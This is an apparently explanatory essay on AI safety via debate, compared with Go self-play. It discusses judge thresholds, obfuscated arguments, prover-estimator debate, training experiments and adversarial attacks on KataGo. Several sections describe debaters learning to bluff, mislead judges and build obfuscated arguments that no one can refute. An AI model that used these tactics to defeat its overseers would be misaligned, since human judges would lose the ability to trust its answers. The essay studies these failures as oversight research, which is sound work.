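A Go program is built to win, but a debate can end in a draw and still succeed, because people train debaters for their answers. In the image experiment, one set of rules let both players name a class and rewarded each for scoring higher than the other. They often named the same class, which made the game a draw whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to show useful evidence. The judge's accuracy alone would therefore have made the method look like a failure. On digits, a judge that couldn't see the named classes was right only 58% of the time, about as often as with random cells. Yet in the debates where each player revealed two cells at once, the first player named the correct digit 94% of the time.

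The experimenters solved this by having the critic name its class last, after all the cells were visible. The critic then can't guarantee a draw in advance, and both players have a reason to choose their cells carefully.

Rewarding only wins can also encourage bluffing. A Go player who is behind may start a risky fight that will probably make the final score worse, because only winning matters. Irving and colleagues expected losing debaters to take similar risks. A debater might look for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important, but might also mislead the judge. Suppose an honest reply is certain to score 0.45, while a bluff has a 30% chance of scoring 0.7 and a 70% chance of scoring 0.1. If a score above 0.5 counts as a win, the bluff wins 30% of the time and the honest reply never does. If the score itself is the reward, the honest reply earns 0.45 and the bluff averages 0.28.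 Graded rewards therefore discourage bluffs of this kind, though not bluffs that work most of the time.

The best answer may also be that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, whereas a Go player can't win by showing that a position is too complicated. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Debaters will claim ignorance about everything if the judge is too generous, and will have to sound more certain than they are if the judge is too strict.

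### Is a good enough judge all that debate needs?

A defender of the comparison can reply that the judge doesn't have to be as reliable as the rules of Go. Irving and colleagues argue from their complexity result that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. The debaters narrow the question down to a step that the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole question.

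Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters eventually agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor" and that both of these are unique, but disagree about whether the object is unique. Someone who doesn't know what the terms mean can still see that the object must be unique. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough.

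Several later experiments support the idea of a threshold. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) ran debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and reported that judges did better as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found some evidence that stronger debaters make judges more accurate, though neither paper trained its debaters to win.

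The most direct evidence comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extended their earlier tests to mathematics in June 2026. Debate improved the verdicts in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In the other three, the judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, benefited from debate in mathematics but not in programming, so the threshold for benefiting from debate depends on the subject.

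Even judges above the threshold relied heavily on the critic. In the stronger of two Qwen pairs, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues call this rubber-stamping, though they note that critics are more often wrong on hard questions, where the judge would make more errors anyway.

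Julian Michael, who worked on the self-play experiment of Arnesen and colleagues, raised two objections. He suspected that macro-F1, the measure of success, favoured debate because judges score higher on it when they accept and reject answers about equally often. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures, which showed gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five combinations. His second objection, which still stands, was that the critic in these tests was free to agree with the proposer and had no reward for winning. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges who face a determined opponent. The tasks also had checkable answers. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines a less structured form of debate.

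If a judge falls below the threshold, the 2018 paper suggests taking a majority vote of several judges. This helps only if the typical judge is right more than half the time, as with votes among copies of a model. In the human study, participants were right more than half the time only after debate. The accuracy of their group votes rose with debate from 43.1% to 62.5%.

AI judges gained less from working in groups. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement. When panels of seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, the judges' individual accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussion.

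The paper also suggests identifying questions that people can't judge confidently. In the human study, 61.3% of all judgments after debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those in which the participant reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgments reached that level of confidence, so a developer who trained on those alone would discard most of the debates.

The threshold may also rise during training. Critics learned to bluff in experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues, which suggests that a judge good enough for ordinary debaters may not be good enough for debaters that have practised against it. Measuring the judge's accuracy once, before training, therefore can't establish that it is above the threshold. A better test, taken from the image experiment, is to keep the judge fixed, make the players stronger and see whether their answers get worse.

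## Can self-play find the strong arguments that the comparison assumes?

A debate can favour a false answer even if the judge never makes a mistake. The judge sees one path through the tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if the critic would have found any decisive objection. Self-play may not produce critics who can do this, although people usually trust it to produce Go players who find strong replies. Some false arguments contain an error that neither debater can find, and self-play has left serious weaknesses even in Go programs.

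### An error that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong. The debate allows only enough time to check one step. Both debaters know the answer is false, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither knows where it is. Bob has to name a step, and if he picks at random he is right 1% of the time. Alice therefore wins 99% of these debates, and Bob needs 100 debates on average to expose her once.

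Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument* in *Debate update*, their 2020 report on debates between people. In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could follow the mistake through 20 halvings because he knew the true counts. If he had to guess which half was wrong each time, he would reach the mistake in about one in a million debates.

If the judge sided with Bob whenever he said he was sure that an error existed, a dishonest Bob could win by saying the same about a true argument of 100 steps. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says is probably flawed. Any step the judge checks is correct in the true argument and almost always correct in the false one.

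Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is, by choosing some number X and arguing that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but knowing which would be a step towards factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because searching for factors looks so different from proving that a primality test works.

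The physics debates worried them more, because false arguments there looked like honest ones. A dishonest debater could build them without knowing where the error was:

1. Choose a claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
3. Defend the claim in the same way, with another claim beneath it.

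After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost any answer.

Honest arguments were long and fragile too. One that the researchers had expanded less than halfway already contained about 30 claims, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. Such small differences matter because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely to be true have only a 29% chance of all being true, compared with 97% if each is 99.9% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

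An honest expert may also be unable to give the real reason for a belief. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems can recognise the right approach from experience, but has to convince a layperson with a much longer argument built from simpler ideas. The expert's intuition may not help them find a mistake in that argument.

### Why this isn't just a hard position

Go players also face positions where neither can find the best move, but they don't have to explain where the opponent went wrong. AlphaGo Zero's policy can assign a high probability to a good move without being able to justify it, and the program benefits simply by playing the move. In debate, Bob may know that the answer is false and still lose, because he has to turn that knowledge into an objection.

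Making a position complicated is also riskier in Go than in debate, because the player who does it has to handle the complications too, and the final count may favour either side. In debate, Alice benefits from an obfuscated argument if neither player can follow it, because an argument that nobody refutes stands.

The PSPACE result avoids the problem because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with limited debaters, one can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify themselves. Debaters who run in polynomial time reduce the power of debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose written proofs a polynomial-time checker can verify, possibly using random choices. Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still handle arguments too large for an unaided person if those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training,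 or robust enough that only many errors could make them wrong. Two later theories develop these exceptions.

### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, known as doubly-efficient debate, avoid the problem by having the debaters write out their reasoning in full. In the 100-step example, Bob would get enough computing time to check every step and name the false one, and a person would check only that step. For a calculation of $T$ steps that uses $S$ units of memory, the debaters in the basic version of the protocol need time of order $T \log T$, and the verifier needs time of order $S \log T$.

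The honest side wins every time if human judgements are consistent. If they vary at random, the honest side only has to be more likely to win than to lose, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. A side that wins two-thirds of independent debates will win a majority of 15 debates 91% of the time.

These guarantees also require debaters who can predict what a person would say about each step. Writing out the whole argument can be impractical too. For a large change to a computer program, the author would have to explain every piece of code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses much of the appeal of the original proposal, which was that a short debate could test an argument far too long to write out.

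The 2023 paper also handles deployment differently from the 2018 proposal. The trained models still debate each answer, but without human judges, and the user trusts the answer only if the second model finds no flaw.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the debate short by changing what Bob has to do. Alice is now a *prover*, who breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob is an *estimator*, who says how likely each subclaim is to be true. He no longer has to find the error, and it is Alice who must show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

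1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
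4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains. If it moves the other way, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

The rounds count down from $k = d$ to $k = 0$, and Alice's reward in each is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, g_k\,(z_k - \hat p_k)$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the probability Bob had already given the claim, and $g_k$ is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The outcome $z_k$ is 1 if the claim turns out true when the protocol draws the answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\rho$ is at least 1, so later rounds count for more. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

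For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. She splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true, and Bob treats them as independent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The claim now has a probability of 0.72, so Alice gains 0.18 on average, before the weighting by $\rho$.

Bob's probabilities work much like a value function. AlphaGo Zero can stop at a leaf because $v$ estimates what lies beyond it, and Bob's estimates cover the subclaims that the debate never examines. Comparing each estimate with the next also resembles temporal-difference learning, a common way to train value functions by moving each forecast towards the one made a step later. Unlike $v$, which forecasts who will win, Bob forecasts whether claims are true, so in Barnes's terms his estimates are values on the tree of reasons, not on the game tree. He also has an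 opponent who benefits from his errors.

In the 100-step example, Bob can defeat the false argument without knowing where the error is. He says that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one, so the whole argument has a probability of 0 and each step has a probability of 0.99. If Alice picks a step and says that 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

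### When a true argument loses

Bob can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are true. Alice then gains 0.01 whichever step she picks, which does little to make up for it if Bob has rejected a correct answer. To rule this out, the theory assumes that arguments are *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

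Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse the majority, so the claim is stable with $\rho = 4$. An argument with 100 steps, all of which must be correct, has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

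The value of $\rho$ also sets the rewards. If there is only one round of splitting and Alice is right, she gets $1/\rho^2$ when Bob is honest. With $\rho$ set to 4, that is 0.0625, but a dishonest Bob can reduce her reward to 0.01 by spreading his doubt over the 100 steps. With $\rho$ set to 100, Bob no longer gains by lying, but Alice's reward for being right falls to 0.0001, a difference so small that it is very hard to learn from. With stable arguments, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like $\rho^d$ instead of $q^d$. For ten subclaims a round and three rounds, that means about 64 debates instead of 1,000 if $\rho$ is 4, ignoring constant factors.

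An unstable argument loses whether or not it is true, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. Alice needs only one stable way to argue for her answer, but she may not know one. The paper gives mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that can depend on every step, and suggests checking those by computer and saving debate for less exact claims. This complicates the evidence from 2026, because the main experiments in debate training used mathematics.

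Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can also answer every subclaim herself, she answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. They recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three new co-authors found the error and fixed it by changing the definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

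The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, and that he needs not too much more computation than Alice when there are few subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, and this factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof doesn't show that self-play would find Bob, because it builds him by a procedure that nobody could run, in which each step requires knowing the true answers.

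### A first attempt at training it

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator. Both started as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge and settled the final claims by majority vote.

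The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the true answer (1 or 0). The prover trained on its rewards after every fifth batch, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training ran for up to 100 batches.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily falling. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model changed little from its starting point. Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 batches.

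In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the players were far from playing the game the theory describes. The prover's subclaims had little relevance to the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because rewards that favour honesty at equilibrium don't guarantee that gradient-based training will reach the equilibrium. That is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because the prover barely changed, so we can't tell where training leads. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator on the correct answer to each subclaim, as judged by the stronger models, whereas in the theory the estimator learns by competing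 with the prover. The result does show that splitting a claim into relevant parts is a separate skill, which the theory assumes the prover already has.

### Does training settle down?

Even players who can find strong replies may not keep finding them. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that training could cycle. As Bob gets better at catching lies, Alice learns to stop lying. Bob then gets no practice and slowly forgets how to catch them, until lying is worthwhile again. In the toy tree, lying becomes worthwhile once Bob's chance of finding the best reply to the wrong answer falls below 20%. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they compared saved versions of their players, but a single training run of limited length can't rule it out.

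Game theory has methods that deal with cycles by looking at average play over the whole of training. A player's *regret* after $T$ rounds is the extra reward the player would have earned by always using the single best move in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(k, j_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(i_t, j_t)$$

$A(i,j)$ is the reward for playing $i$ when the opponent plays $j$, and $i_t$ and $j_t$ are the moves in round $t$. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, even if their play in individual rounds keeps changing.

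Ordinary methods for reducing regret have to consider every move, which is impossible when a move can be any paragraph of text. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the player has an *oracle*, a procedure that returns the best response to the opponent's past moves. An exact oracle isn't enough, because always playing the best response to the past makes the player predictable. If the oracle adds random noise to each move's score before choosing, total regret grows only like $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $N$ is the number of possible moves.

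The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of $N$. Suppose a statement is 100 tokens long and each token is one of 50,000. $N$ then has 470 digits, but $\ln N$ is only about 1,080. Ignoring constant factors, regret per round would fall to 0.1 after about 108,000 rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on debates between copies of GPT-3.5, with another copy as the judge, using 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. After each round, the judge gave its probabilities for the two answers. The researchers added noise to the probabilities that the debaters saw, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. All three versions produced more correct verdicts than no randomness did, but only the improvement from doing both was statistically significant, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.045. Since they tried three versions, that result could easily be due to chance.

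More importantly, the experiment didn't train the debaters. It tested whether some randomness helps prompted debaters, so it provides little evidence about whether self-play converges. The theory also has gaps. It covers the average of all the strategies used during training, while a developer normally deploys only the latest model. It also assumes an oracle that can find the best response, which Bob can't do when he faces an obfuscated argument.

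### What self-play missed in Go

Go should be an easier case, because its rules are exact and Go programs can search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. During search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

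Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human player. Even with 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Its value function is badly wrong about these positions, and deeper search only partly compensates. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without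 computer help.

This weakness is called *exploitability*, which is how much more than the minimax value the best possible opponent can get. Two optimal players who alternate colours would each win half their games on average. An opponent that wins 97% therefore shows that KataGo, with that amount of search, is exploitable by at least 47 percentage points.

KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents, which is arguably what matters for its users. People had used it for years to study Go, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A debate-trained model could similarly give excellent answers to ordinary questions even if a specialised opponent could beat it in debate. But debate training rewards the proposer for finding arguments that the critic can't answer, so the proposer may well learn to exploit an unusual weakness in the critic.

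Practising against the attack gave KataGo only limited protection. From December 2022, its developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won none of 50 games against a version with 32 simulations per move. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with 4,096 simulations, using a variation of the same trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions, which had more than twice as much of this practice. A new adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at 512 simulations. It used a new trick that didn't involve rings and in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. The new attack was less effective than the old one when KataGo searched more.

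Self-play had made KataGo very strong against players like itself, the kind of opponent it met in training. When both players misjudge the same positions, neither learns to exploit them, and their games show no sign of a problem. This is a particular danger in debate, where the judge takes the absence of a good objection as evidence for the answer. If Alice and Bob share weights, they may also share a mistaken belief, and then Bob will not object to Alice's error.

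A separate opponent can reveal weaknesses that self-play misses. The researchers who attacked KataGo used essentially the test that Buhl and colleagues proposed, in which Bob keeps training while Alice stays fixed. Their experiments also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. They first beat KataGo by tricking it into ending the game too early. After they added a rule that stopped this completely, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it won with the ring attack.
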